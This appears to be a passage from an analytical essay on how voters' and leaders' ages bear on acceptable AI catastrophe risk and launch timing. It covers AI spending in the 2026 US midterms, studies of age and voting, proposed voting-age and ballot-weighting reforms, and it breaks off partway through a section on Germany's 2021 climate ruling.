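Here m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year, and r is the rate at which safety work lowers the risk, 0.105 a year. At this level of risk, what a person stands to lose by dying during a short wait equals what she gains from the extra safety and from living through the wait itself. At 55, an American's hazard is about 0.0062 a year, so the highest acceptable risk is 0.0055/0.1112, or 4.9%.

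The table applies this to 2024 American death rates. Its last column shows how long each person would choose to wait if the risk were 20% today, allowing for the rise in their death rate as they age. The figures are calculated from these assumptions and do not come from Bostrom.

| Person | Age | Highest acceptable risk | Preferred wait if the risk is 20% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adult | 20 | 0% | 23 years |
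| Median adult | 48 | 2.8% | 11 years |
| Median midterm voter | 55 | 4.9% | 8 years |
| Old adult | 80 | 30% | None |

Moving from the median adult to the median voter raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while the gap between the 20-year-old and the 80-year-old is 30 points. The increase is small because death rates are still low in a person's forties and fifties. The median voter's seven extra years of age add only about a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly risk of dying.

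A two-point difference in risk can still change the launch date by years. The median voter would launch three years before the median adult. If the country instead voted again every year, the median voter would always be about 55, because younger people would join the electorate as older ones died. She would postpone the launch for 13 years, until the risk reached 4.9%. If every adult voted, the wait would be about 19 years. More than a quarter of people aged 80 at the start of those extra five or six years would die during them.

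The age of the electorate would make even less difference if a successful launch only halved everyone's death rate. The median adult would then accept a risk of about 1.4%, and the median voter about 2.2%.

An older electorate can be in less of a hurry if its members live longer. Japan's median voter, at 58, has about a 0.4% chance of dying within a year, compared with 0.6% for the American median voter, at 55. By the same formula, the Japanese voter would accept a risk of about 3%, less than the American would.

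Ageing over the next few decades would not change the choice of AI speed much. Projections put the median age in 2050 at about 43 in the United States and 53 in Japan. If American voters age as much as the population, the median midterm voter will be about 59 and would accept a risk of about 6.5% at present death rates. Japan's median voter would be in her early sixties and would accept about 5%. If medicine improves in the meantime, both figures will be lower.

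All of this assumes that people vote for whatever gives them the most years of life. Surveys give little support to this assumption. Pew found that almost the same share of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly. If opinions don't follow age, the median voter on AI could be 30 or 75, and an older electorate wouldn't necessarily choose a different speed.

### Politicians and company heads

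No country has held a national vote on when to launch a superintelligence, and legislators, presidents and company executives have more direct control over the speed of AI than voters do. The age gaps among these leaders are much larger than the gap between the median adult and the median voter. When the current Congress began in January 2025, the median age was 57.5 in the House of Representatives and 64.7 in the Senate. President Trump is 80, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, is 73. The heads of the leading American AI developers are mostly younger. Sam Altman is 41, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is 42, Dario Amodei is 43, Demis Hassabis is 50 and Elon Musk is 55.

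| Decision-maker | Age | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median of these five company heads | 43 | 2% |
| Median House member | 57.5 | 6% |
| Median senator | 64.7 | 10% |
| President Trump | 80 | 30% |

These figures use average American death rates. Politicians and executives are richer than most people and have better doctors, so they probably have lower death rates and less to gain from haste than the table suggests.

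If these people cared only about their own years of life, the company heads would be the most cautious people in the table and the president the least cautious. Trump fits that pattern, but Sanders does not, and neither do the five company heads, who have all spent years racing to build more powerful systems. Profit, fear of China and beliefs about the size of the danger explain their behaviour better than their ages do.

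American law-making also gives some of these people more power than a simple majority vote would. In NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a spokesman for an industry-backed campaign group points out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If support for delay fell strictly with age, a bill to slow AI would need the vote of the 60th-youngest senator, who is probably in their late sixties. The president could still veto the bill, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. When a bill fails, companies can continue at their own pace, so these rules favour speed even if nobody in Congress considers how long they have left to live.

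### AI in the midterms of November 2026

The 2026 midterms were the first national elections in which groups for and against stricter AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars. One of these groups, Leading the Future, wants light federal rules. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. It had raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First, which is unrelated to the research company of the same name, supports stricter oversight. Its campaign arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

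Both groups concentrated on primaries, where voters choose each party's candidate. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. His defeat also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that the defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety and that Brockman, under pressure from OpenAI's employees, cancelled a further $25 million donation.

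| Group | Spending | Candidates backed for Congress | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

The success rates are 85% and 59%, but they are weak evidence of influence. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats and would have won without its help, and two of its races were still undecided when NDTV Profit published these figures. Some winners may also disappoint the group. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among those it helped most, wants federal guardrails on AI and said that it "could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids".

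The AI industry's spending had poor results in close races. Groups linked to Leading the Future supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Reports of their spending on her range from $4.1 million (NDTV Profit) to $4.8 million (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that wants stronger safeguards, spent more than $1 million against two congressional candidates, both of whom lost. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio won after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). It would be a mistake to credit AI with these results, because Democrats gained almost everywhere and voters had larger complaints. Before the election, voters ranked the economy as the most important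 issue (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*).

Two thirds of voters nevertheless said in NBC's exit poll that AI would harm society more than help it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor, though not the most important, for more than half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having a data centre in their community.

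Neither broadcaster appears to have published its AI results by age, so it is unclear how 80-year-olds answered. But the totals show that young voters alone did not produce the hostility. Voters under 30 cast at most about 11% of the votes. Even if all of them had said that AI would do more harm than good, about 63% of voters aged 30 or over would have had to say the same for the total to reach two thirds.

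Young voters ranked the economy and jobs first, then health care and the war with Iran, according to The Moderate Voice. AI was mainly one worry among several. Los Angeles Times' *Young voters overwhelmingly backed Democrats this year* (2026) quotes Dakota Hall, who runs a progressive youth organisation, warning that young people could turn against the Democrats if the party fails to lower the cost of living, regulate AI and tackle corruption.

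Age did divide the parties' voters sharply:

| Age | Voted for a Democratic House candidate |
|---|---|
| 18–29 | 71% |
| 30–44 | 59% |
| 45–64 | 49% |
| 65 and over | 47% |

These are CIRCLE's early figures, and its later estimate for the youngest group is 66%. Going by the early figures, the age of the electorate could affect AI policy more through party loyalty than through how long voters have left to live. If people under 30 had cast a fifth of the votes, matching their share of adults, instead of a tenth, the Democratic lead would have grown by roughly four percentage points. That would decide many close races, and Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too quickly. Young people who voted Democratic because of rent or the war would then also have helped to slow AI.

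The effect could easily reverse, because young people's votes change sharply from one election to the next. They favoured Democratic House candidates by 14 points in 2024 and by 46 in the early 2026 figures. KPBS's *Turnout fueled historic midterm shift toward Democrats among young voters* (2026) reports that a third of the young people who voted Democratic in 2026 had not voted two years earlier. Some had just turned 18. Changes like these within two years can matter more than decades of population ageing.

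### Longer lives and rule by the old

Sara Suzuki, a CIRCLE researcher, told KPBS that young people are "fed up with living in a gerontocracy", a society ruled by the old. If AI medicine succeeds, there could be many more old people, and they could stay in power for longer. Elon Musk has argued that longer lives would make society stagnate. Peter Clarke, writing in Merion West, summarises the argument as the claim that old people's views get stuck in the past, they stop innovating and they vote for backward-looking politicians. Clarke favours using AI to extend life, but accepts that this largely describes old people today. He also raises the possibility that only the very rich could afford the treatments and would gather more wealth and power the longer they lived.

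Whether a longer-lived electorate would take more risks with technology depends on how people came to live longer. If doctors kept frail people alive for a few more years without making them healthier, more voters would have high death rates and few years left. But if treatments restored people's health, old voters could still have a great deal to lose. If AI well short of superintelligence halved death rates at every age, and the median voter became 60 instead of 55, the formula above implies that she would accept a catastrophe risk of about 3.3% to launch a superintelligence, down from 4.9% now. An 80-year-old with the death rate of a 20-year-old would have no more reason to hurry than the 20-year-old.

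Old people could become more willing to wait for superintelligence if weaker AI first produced good medical treatments. If a government slowed all AI, including the AI used in drug research, they would still face the high death rates that give them a reason to rush.

This reply to Musk addresses people's incentives but not his point about outdated views. A healthy woman of 150 might want to protect the next thousand years of her life and still judge a new danger by what she learned in her first thirty years. That would be a cohort effect, and it would last much longer than cohort effects do now because the people who hold old opinions would no longer die. People can change their minds, as young Americans did about AI between 2024 and 2026, but nobody knows how readily they would after a century of adult life.

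The young would also become a small minority. If Americans kept having about 3.6 million babies a year and almost nobody died, people aged 18 to 29 would fall from a fifth of adults to about 7% in a century, leaving immigration aside. They could agree with older people about the risk of catastrophe and still lose every vote where their interests differ, such as one on whether people with perfect health and 80 years' experience should ever have to give up their jobs.

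## Whether older voters favour their own age group: schools, climate policy and COVID-19

An older electorate can change the speed of AI only if people vote for what benefits their own age group. Three earlier disputes give some idea of whether they do. School taxes cost retired people money and mainly benefit families with children. Climate policy costs money now and prevents damage that today's oldest voters will mostly not live to see. During the COVID-19 pandemic, restrictions mainly protected old people, while the young gave up schooling, work and social contact.

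### School spending

*Demographic Structure and the Political Economy of Public Education* (Poterba, 1997) examined school spending in 48 American states in 1961, 1971, 1981 and 1991. It measured how spending per child changed within each state as the share of people over 65 changed, allowing for national trends and for income, federal aid and home ownership. When that share rose by a tenth, spending per child fell by about 2.5%. A rise from 10.8% to 13%, a typical difference in the data, was associated with a fall of almost 5%.

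Spending per person on other services rose slightly with a state's share of old people, so a general dislike of public spending doesn't explain the lower spending on schools. Self-interest might, but Poterba points out that old people may instead need so many other services that less money is left for schools, even if nobody votes against school funding.

His result is also fragile. When he allowed for how many people in each state lived in urban areas, the estimated effect shrank by almost half and could have been due to chance.

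Later studies of smaller areas found weaker effects. Ladd and Murray (2001), in *Intergenerational conflict reconsidered*, followed counties instead of states and could not distinguish the direct effect of older people on school spending from zero. Harris, Evans and Schwab (2001), in *Education Spending in an Aging America*, found a modest effect in school districts. Figlio and Fletcher (2010), in *Suburbanization, Demographic Change and the Consequences for School Finance*, repeated that calculation and got nearly the same result. They estimated that a rise from 10.8% to 13% in the share of people over 65 would lower a district's revenue per pupil by about 2%.

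The size of the areas being compared matters partly because people move. Suppose one town spends $12,000 on each child and its neighbour spends $8,000, and retired people move to the second town for its lower taxes. A researcher comparing towns would find that older towns spend less, although nobody had changed their vote. Comparing states avoids this problem because these moves happen within one state. But states differ in many other ways, and local voters make many of the decisions about school budgets.

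Moves of this kind should make the effect in districts look too large, yet it is smaller than the effect in states. Harris and colleagues suggest that house prices explain the difference. An older homeowner may vote for better local schools because she expects them to raise her house's value. She has no such reason to support a state programme that improves schools everywhere.

Figlio and Fletcher tried to remove the effect of people moving. They studied the suburbs of 20 cities in the Northeast and Midwest, where young families had settled after the Second World War. They used death rates to predict how old each district would become if everyone stayed until they died and a newcomer of average age replaced them. The predictions matched the districts' actual average ages fairly well, with correlations of 0.78 in 1980 and 0.70 in 1990. Districts that aged in this way raised less money per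 pupil, particularly in metropolitan areas where a larger share of children than of old people were nonwhite. Age may therefore matter more when old voters see the children as belonging to another group. The findings may not apply to the whole country, because the link between age and school revenue was already stronger in these suburbs than elsewhere.

These studies all infer votes from budgets, but *Intergenerational Conflict and the Political Economy of School Spending* (Balsdon and Brunner, 2003) used a survey. In October 2002, it asked 2,007 potential voters in California how they would vote on a $13 billion state bond, mostly for school buildings, and on a hypothetical bond for their own district's schools. The table shows support among homeowners without children under 18.

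| Age | State bond | Local bond |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 78% | 78% |
| 35–44 | 62% | 70% |
| 45–54 | 53% | 64% |
| 55–64 | 53% | 63% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 64% |

Support for the two bonds fell with age only until voters reached their late forties and early fifties. People over 65 were no less willing to pay than people 20 years younger, and most of them supported both bonds. Among homeowners with children in public school, age made no clear difference. These voters seem to have cared more about whether they had a child at school than about how many years they had left to live.

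The youngest group in the survey table had only 68 people, so its percentages could be off by about ten points. The state bond question also gave the bond's full cost, while the local question mentioned no cost. That could lower support for the state bond, though it doesn't obviously explain why support for it fell more with age. Balsdon and Brunner could not tell whether older people supported local schools for the sake of their house prices or out of concern for the young.

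The date of an election can also change how much influence old voters have. Kogan et al. (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, combined records of more than 10,000 American school tax votes with data on who took part. Old people were the most overrepresented group in special elections, which have low turnout. According to a summary by Good Authority, a political science website, school tax and bond measures failed more often in special elections in three of the four states studied. Old people's larger share of the vote is one likely reason. Another is that school districts choose many of these dates themselves, so the measures put to special elections may differ from the rest.

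Like a school tax, a pause in AI would require old people to give up something for the young. But taxpayers know what they will pay, whereas nobody knows which treatments a pause would delay or whether they would work. A pause might also save a retired woman's life by preventing a catastrophe, while a new classroom does little for her. Both differences give her less reason to oppose a pause than a school tax. But if she were convinced that AI would soon cure her, she would have far more at stake than a tax bill. A pause also resembles the state bond more than the local one, because it would not raise the price of her house.

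### Swiss votes on benefits and the environment

Swiss citizens vote on national questions several times a year, so researchers can compare how age groups vote on many subjects. In *The Generation Gap in Direct Democracy*, Ahlfeldt, Maennig and Mueller (2018) analysed surveys taken after 305 referendums between 1981 and 2017, covering about 178,000 individual votes. The table shows how much more often 20-year-olds took the named side than 80-year-olds did, after allowing for differences such as income and education.

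| Side of the vote | Referendums | Gap in favour of the young |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal rather than conservative | 145 | about 6 points |
| More environmental protection | 48 | about 10 points |
| Benefits for workers and families with children | 33 | more than 15 points |
| More redistribution and public spending | 79 | no steady trend |

In the votes on benefits for workers and families, support dropped sharply around age 60, when many people retire. The drop came mainly from referendums on unemployment benefits and on lowering the retirement age, neither of which can benefit someone who has already retired. Self-interest is the most likely explanation, because a gradual change in outlook would not produce such a sudden drop.

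Self-interest explains other votes poorly. Neither the 13 referendums on state pensions nor the seven on education spending showed a clear trend by age, though retired people would seem to have the most immediate interest in pensions. Younger people may have supported pensions because they expected to draw one later or because their parents relied on them. Political scientists have often found that self-interest predicts opinions only weakly unless the personal stakes are large and easy to see, and the Swiss votes follow that pattern.

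The environmental referendums covered energy, transport and nature protection, so they only partly reflect opinion on climate policy. More than half were about cleaner transport, and those showed no clear trend by age. The ten-point gap therefore came mainly from votes on energy and nature protection.

Such a gap could be a cohort effect if people born later grew up caring more about the environment. To separate the effects of age and birth year, Ahlfeldt and colleagues ranked 14 age groups in each five-year period by how far left or right they voted. A national swing that moves everyone equally does not change this ranking. The researchers then checked whether people born in the same five years moved through the ranking as they aged.

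On this scale, a group can move at most one step for each year it ages. Across all subjects, groups moved to the right by 0.74 steps a year before adjusting for when people were born and by 0.62 steps afterwards, so most of the gap came from ageing. On the environment, people became less supportive at a fairly steady rate as they aged, but those born from 1946 onwards were more supportive than earlier generations had been at the same age.

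When an event changes the views of one age group more than another, as has happened with AI since 2023, the method can wrongly count some of that change as an effect of ageing. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. Converting them back into votes shows that an extra year of age lowered the chance of voting for the left-wing side by only 0.13 percentage points, or about eight points over 60 years.

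In the version published in 2022, Ahlfeldt and colleagues attribute the ageing effect to people's interests rather than to growing used to the status quo. On this view, old voters reject policies that cost money now and bring benefits only after their deaths. Environmental votes are weak evidence for this, because nearly 80% of them either supported both change and the environment or opposed both. People who disliked the policy would therefore usually have voted the same way as people who disliked any change.

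The ageing of the electorate changed few Swiss referendum results. Ahlfeldt and colleagues estimate that at least five of the 97 referendums since 2004 would have gone the other way if the mix of ages among voters had stayed as it was in the early 1980s. The effect would probably also be small in the United States, where the median midterm voter is about seven years older than the median adult. If Americans' votes on AI varied with age as much as Swiss votes did on average, that gap would shift the vote by about one percentage point. The shift would be about two points if they varied as much as Swiss votes on benefits for workers and families. Either shift could decide a close vote, but neither would overturn a large majority for caution.

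Slowing AI resembles climate policy in that the sacrifices come early and people with many years left have the most to gain. But damage from warming builds up over decades, so an 80-year-old can expect to miss most of it, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill her within a few years. That gives her a selfish reason to support AI safety that she lacks for climate policy. She may also have a reason to oppose slowing AI, since it could delay a cure for her illness, which cutting carbon emissions normally would not. Voters can change climate policy as the damage appears, and the Swiss have voted on energy repeatedly, but an AI catastrophe might leave no voters to change course.

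### Restrictions during the pandemic

During the pandemic, the young had to make sacrifices for the old. An 80-year-old was about 300 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as a 25-year-old. Although the 80-year-old had fewer years left to live, her expected loss in years of life was still about 50 times as great. If people had judged restrictions only by their own risk of death, most young adults would have had little reason to accept them.

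Many younger adults accepted the COVID-19 restrictions, at least at first. When Britain went into lockdown in March 2020, 93% of adults supported it in a YouGov poll taken within a day of the announcement. Adults under 40 make up a little over a third of British adults, so even if everyone who did not support the lockdown was under 40, about four in five people in that age group must have supported it. The poll was taken at a frightening moment, before people knew how long the restrictions would last, and some who supported the rules may have found them harder to follow for a year.

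Swiss voters approved their country's COVID-19 law in three referendums, in June 2021, November 2021 and June 2023, with between 60% and 62% in favour each time. Even if people over 65 cast a third of the votes and all voted yes, about 40% of younger voters must also have voted yes for the total to reach 60%. These votes are a loose test, because the law included financial help for workers and businesses as well as health measures.

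Neither total shows how support varied by age, so old people may well have been more supportive. The totals do rule out a split in which the old voted for protection and nearly all the young voted against it. They don't show why young people agreed. Some feared the virus themselves, some wanted to protect their parents, and others thought overwhelmed hospitals would be bad for everyone.

School closures are harder to use as a test. Much of the harm fell on pupils, who faced little danger from the virus but were mostly too young to vote. A 25-year-old without children lost no lessons and faced little risk, so he had little selfish reason to take either side. Parents had to weigh their children's education and their own need to work against the danger of infection at home. A retired person might want schools shut for her own safety, or open for her grandchildren's sake. Comparing people with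 and without children at school, as in the California survey, would therefore reveal more about self-interest than comparing age groups.

A pause in AI would reverse the roles, since old people would give up possible treatments partly to protect the young. Many young people accepted restrictions in 2020, which makes it more plausible that old people would accept a pause but doesn't prove that they would. Young adults could expect to return to normal life after the restrictions ended, whereas an 80-year-old might not live to see the end of a long pause.

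During the pandemic, people could also watch deaths rise and fall, and governments tightened or relaxed the rules in response. AI may not provide such evidence, because a catastrophe that killed everyone at once would give no such warning. Waiting also had a clearer purpose in the pandemic, since researchers could test a vaccine on volunteers and measure how well it worked before governments relied on it. Nobody has a comparable trial to show that a superintelligence is safe, so voters asked to wait for AI safety research would have a less clear idea of when the wait would end.

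## Changing who votes: votes at 16, proxy votes for children and age-weighted ballots

A ten-year-old American can expect to live almost 70 more years, but she cannot vote on anything that might shorten her life. Being excluded from decisions on most laws does her little lasting harm, because she can help repeal a bad tax once she turns 18, but she could not reverse a catastrophe that killed everyone. Children make up more than a fifth of Americans, so a vote on the speed of AI would exclude many of the people with the most years to lose.

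Delay can do irreversible harm too, because an 80-year-old may die before a treatment arrives, and no later election can undo that. People aged 80 or over can vote, but they make up only about one in 20 American adults, so younger voters can easily outvote them. Caution does not benefit all children either, since a child with a fatal disease may need faster medical progress as urgently as a sick 80-year-old does.

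Another objection to age-weighted ballots is that citizens are equals. The legal scholar Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, describes voting as a way for a community to make choices together. Everyone should vote for what they think is best for the whole community, and every vote should count the same. On this view, a 20-year-old has no claim to a vote that counts for more just because she has more years ahead of her, since she isn't supposed to be voting in her own interest. Fishkin accepts, however, that the present system often represents people under 18 poorly.

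### Votes at 16

The British government wants to lower the voting age from 18 to 16 for all UK elections. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) argues that decisions the government makes now will affect young people for their entire lives, so it is fair to let them vote. The Representation of the People Bill would also let people register at 14. Sixteen-year-olds can already vote for the Scottish and Welsh parliaments.

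The House of Commons debated changes to the Representation of the People Bill on 2 September 2026 (Hansard, *Representation of the People Bill*, 2026), and the bill reached the House of Lords later that month. The Lords were still examining it in late November and had yet to consider at least one proposed amendment (UK Parliament, *Lord Pack's amendment, After Clause 84*), so the bill was not law at the start of December.

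Some peers want to stop or weaken the change. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) lists amendments that would keep the voting age at 18, set it at 17 or require a referendum. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age to* reports that Lord Udny-Lister, a Conservative, accused Labour of "gerrymandering the franchise" to help itself. The minister replied that other critics expected the new voters to choose smaller parties, and that the two complaints could not both be true. The lower voting age will probably become law, because the Conservative leadership in the Lords will not oppose a change that Labour promised in its manifesto.

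Sixteen-year-olds have voted in large numbers elsewhere. In Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds told an Electoral Commission survey that they had voted, compared with 54% of people aged 18 to 24. Few elections attract as much interest as that referendum, but Austria shows a similar pattern. It has allowed voting at 16 in all elections since 2007, according to Linternaute's *Droit de vote à 16 ans* (2026). Using official records from two Austrian cities, Eva Zeglovits and Julian Aichholzer found higher turnout at 16 and 17 than at 18 to 20. Many 16-year-olds still live with their parents and attend school, which may make voting easier.

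Austrian research also casts doubt on the fear that 16-year-olds choose badly. Markus Wagner and colleagues compared voters' opinions with the positions of the parties they voted for, and found that voters under 18 picked parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did. This doesn't show what 16-year-olds would want done about AI.

The effect on the median voter would be small. Lord Udny-Lister puts the number of new voters at 1.7 million. Because they would all be younger than the current median voter, the median would move down past half that number of existing voters, or about 850,000. Britain has roughly 900,000 people of each age around 50, so the median age would fall by about a year if the new voters voted as often as everyone else.

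### Votes that parents cast for their children

A voting age of 16 would still exclude most children. In 1986 the demographer Paul Demeny proposed that parents vote on their behalf. In a common version, each parent casts an extra half vote for each child, so a couple with two children has four votes instead of two.

Demeny hoped that governments would then do more to encourage births. Others took up the idea in Japan as a way to make pension reform easier. The demographers Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov calculated that Demeny voting would reduce the share of Japanese votes cast by people of pension age in 2050 from 46.4% to 39.8%.

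If American parents could vote on behalf of their children, and did so as often as they cast their own votes, the median midterm voter would be about 50 instead of 55, by a rough calculation. Americans are about 30 on average when a child is born, so most parents of the country's 73 million children are between 30 and 50.

Fishkin objects that voting for a child is different from choosing the child's medical treatment. Parents choose treatment because they are responsible for that child, but a vote helps decide what happens to everyone, including people without children. With proxy votes, a childless woman of 40 would have a third as much say as a mother of the same age raising four children with a partner. Fishkin would rather let teenagers vote for themselves.

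Parents may also use the extra votes for their own purposes, and nobody could check because the ballot is secret. There is limited evidence that some parents would not do this. John's *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?* cites a Japanese survey in which a sizeable minority of parents chose a different party when asked to vote on their child's behalf. On AI, a father with a healthy daughter and a sick mother might vote for caution with his daughter's ballot and for speed with his own.

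Stephanopoulos (2025) would give children's votes to young adults, who were recently children themselves and probably think more like children than parents do. If every adult voted, this would lower the median voter's age from 48 to about 39, the median age of the whole population. But young adults vote at low rates, so much of the extra voting power would go unused unless officials gave more weight to the votes of those who did turn out.

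### Ballots weighted by age

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs went further and considered taking votes away from the old. His 1998 paper *The Disfranchisement of the Elderly, and Other Attempts to Secure Intergenerational Justice* identified at least seven ways to shift electoral power between age groups, including ending the right to vote at a certain age. He favoured giving more young people the vote. He judged voting systems by whether they led to just results, an approach many democrats find hard to accept because it treats an equal vote as a tool that a society may put aside when another works better.

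In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill suggested a milder scheme. Future people cannot vote, but young people will live further into the future than old people, so he thought that giving them more power might make governments plan further ahead. He called the idea interesting and said that it needed much more study before he would endorse it. His weights fall roughly in line with remaining life expectancy:

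| Age | Weight of one vote |
|---|---|
| 18–27 | 6 |
| 28–37 | 5 |
| 38–47 | 4 |
| 48–57 | 3 |
| 58–67 | 2 |
| 68 and over | 1 |

These weights would lower the age of the median American voter from 55 to 40, according to figures MacAskill cites. Young people would still not dominate elections, because there are too few of them and they vote too rarely.

MacAskill defends the scheme as equal treatment over a lifetime, much as Daniels defends age rules in health care, because everyone's vote would have a weight of 6 when they are young and 1 when they are old. The scheme would also make up for some of the votes people lose by dying early. With equal votes, someone who dies at 60 can vote for 42 years, or 58% of the 72 years that someone who dies at 90 can vote. Under MacAskill's weights, the person who dies at 60 would have 83% of the lifetime voting power of the person who dies at 90.

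But a woman who is 80 when the scheme begins never had the extra voting power in her twenties. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, argues that age rules treat everyone alike as long as governments phase them in properly. MacAskill suggests either making sure that nobody has less voting power over a lifetime than under the old system, or waiting 20 years before starting. Either would be fairer to people who are now old, but with a 20-year wait the scheme couldn't affect any decisions about AI in the meantime.

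### Equal respect and unequal stakes

Critics say that giving one citizen six times the voting power of another fails to respect them equally. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, replies that equal respect requires equal power only when people have equal stakes. If a decision will shape one person's life and barely affect another's, he thinks giving them the same say disrespects the first person.

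Angell then argues that elections usually affect the young more. A parliament deals with nearly every area of policy, so he assumes its decisions affect everyone about equally for each year they live under them. Many of those decisions last because later parliaments find them hard to undo. Someone who will live under them for 60 years therefore has more at stake than someone who will live under them for nine. Angell presents this as a presumption with exceptions.

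The speed of AI could be one of the exceptions. If a successful launch brought 1,400 more years of life, the grandmother in the earlier example had three times as much at stake in a year's delay as her 20-year-old grandchild. By Angell's own principle, her vote should then count for more. If the launch only halved the death rate, the grandchild had much more at stake and should have far more say. The right weights would depend on what AI medicine can do, which is one of the main things voters disagree about.

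Life expectancy also varies with sex, race and wealth. Weighting votes by each person's own life expectancy would give a woman more power than a man of the same age, and a rich man more than a poor one. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *One Future, One Vote* describes using the national average for each birth year instead, so that people of the same age have equal votes. Poor people would then have more weight than their own life expectancy would give them.

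Angell shows how a government could go further and give everyone the same total voting power over a lifetime. Suppose two men each get 100 votes for life. One lives through four elections and has 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and the other lives through five and has roughly 33, 27, 20, 13 and 7. To set these numbers, officials would have to know in advance when each man would die. The political theorists Poama and Volacu conclude in *Too old to vote?* that schemes to reduce older people's influence are almost impossible to apply and would not work reliably across political settings.

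Weights also tempt people to choose a voting system for the results it will produce. The Week's *When should a young person's vote count for more* (2024) reports that 71% of voters under 25 voted to remain in the European Union in Britain's 2016 referendum, while 64% of those over 65 voted to leave. By one calculation, weighting by age would have reversed the result. Estimates of how each age group voted in the 2026 American midterms suggest that MacAskill's weights would have increased the Democrats' lead by roughly six or seven percentage points. Republicans would see that as cheating, although Stephanopoulos points out that extra votes for young adults would have helped their party at times in the past.

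### Are young voters more far-sighted?

Little evidence supports MacAskill's hope that younger voters would make governments plan further ahead. John reviews experiments in which people choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Some found that patience falls with age, about as many found that it rises, and others found no difference. Most used waits of less than a year. Only three used waits of ten years or more, and their results also conflicted.

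John gives more weight to how people judge policies. Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked 1,213 American adults about imaginary reforms to public pensions that would cost money now and prevent larger costs later. Age made no discernible difference. People resisted the reforms mainly because they doubted that the reforms would work or that later politicians would keep to them. Swiss voters did differ by age on the environment, but John considers the ten-point gap between 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds small. If the same doubts guide opinion on AI, good evidence that a pause would make AI safer could increase support for a pause more than a younger electorate would.

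John proposes an assembly of randomly chosen people under about 40, with the power to make the legislature read and answer its advice. Thirty years later, a new assembly would judge how well that advice had served the future and set the original members' pension bonuses accordingly. The new members' bonuses would depend on the next assembly's judgement, so each assembly would have a reason to look further ahead. This could work for pensions or flood defences. It would add little protection against extinction, because nobody would be left to withhold the bonus, and members who feared extinction would already have a stronger reason than a bonus to prevent it.

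### How far these reforms could change the pace of AI

The table applies the earlier formula for acceptable risk, with the same assumptions, to each reform in the United States.

| Who votes | Median age | Highest acceptable risk | Preferred wait if the risk is 20% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm voters now | 55 | 4.9% | 8 years |
| Voting from 16 | about 54.5 | 4.7% | 8 years |
| Parents vote for children | about 50 | 3.3% | 10 years |
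| Every adult votes | 48 | 2.8% | 11 years |
| MacAskill's weights | 40 | 1.4% | 14 years |

Full turnout would make more difference than giving parents extra votes for their children, and everyone's vote would still count equally. Britain has a similar turnout gap. The University of Bath's *An egalitarian answer to gerontocracy* cites an estimate that people over 65 were almost twice as likely as those under 25 to vote in the 2024 general election.

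With real voters, the result would probably shift much less than the table suggests. Pew found that nearly the same share of every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly, so giving some ages more weight would hardly change the national figure. Reweighting adults' votes could still affect the rules for AI companies by changing which party governs.

Few countries put decisions about the pace of AI to a direct vote. None of these reforms would remove the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, the president's veto or company executives' control over training schedules. Age-weighted votes would almost certainly require an amendment to the US Constitution, which takes two thirds of both chambers of Congress and three quarters of the states. Britain's lower voting age is much closer to taking effect, but the country's next general election may not come until August 2029, and most of the companies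 building the most advanced AI are American.

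## Protecting the young without votes: courts and commissioners in Germany, Montana and Wales

Even with votes at 16 or extra votes for parents, a majority could leave heavy burdens for people too young or too few to stop it. Some countries also give the young protections that a majority cannot easily outvote. Courts can enforce constitutional rights, and official commissioners can speak for future generations. These protections have mostly been used on climate change.

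### The German climate order

Germany's Climate Change Act of 2019 required greenhouse gas emissions to fall at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030. For later years, it only required the government to set further limits in 2025. Several groups, including young activists from the Fridays for Future school strikes, challenged the Act as too weak. One of the activists, Luisa Neubauer, said the case was about "our generation, our lives", as Fortune (2021) reports.

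Germany's Federal Constitutional Court partly agreed in March 2021. It found that the state had not breached its duty to protect the complainants' lives and health, and it accepted the 55% target. The complainants won because the Act endangered their freedom after 2030.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) starts from a clause in Germany's constitution that obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life. Parliament had defined this as keeping global warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. Any such limit implies a budget for how much carbon dioxide the country may still emit. Nobody can yet remove the gas from the air on a large scale, so each tonne emitted before 2030 permanently reduces what is left for later.

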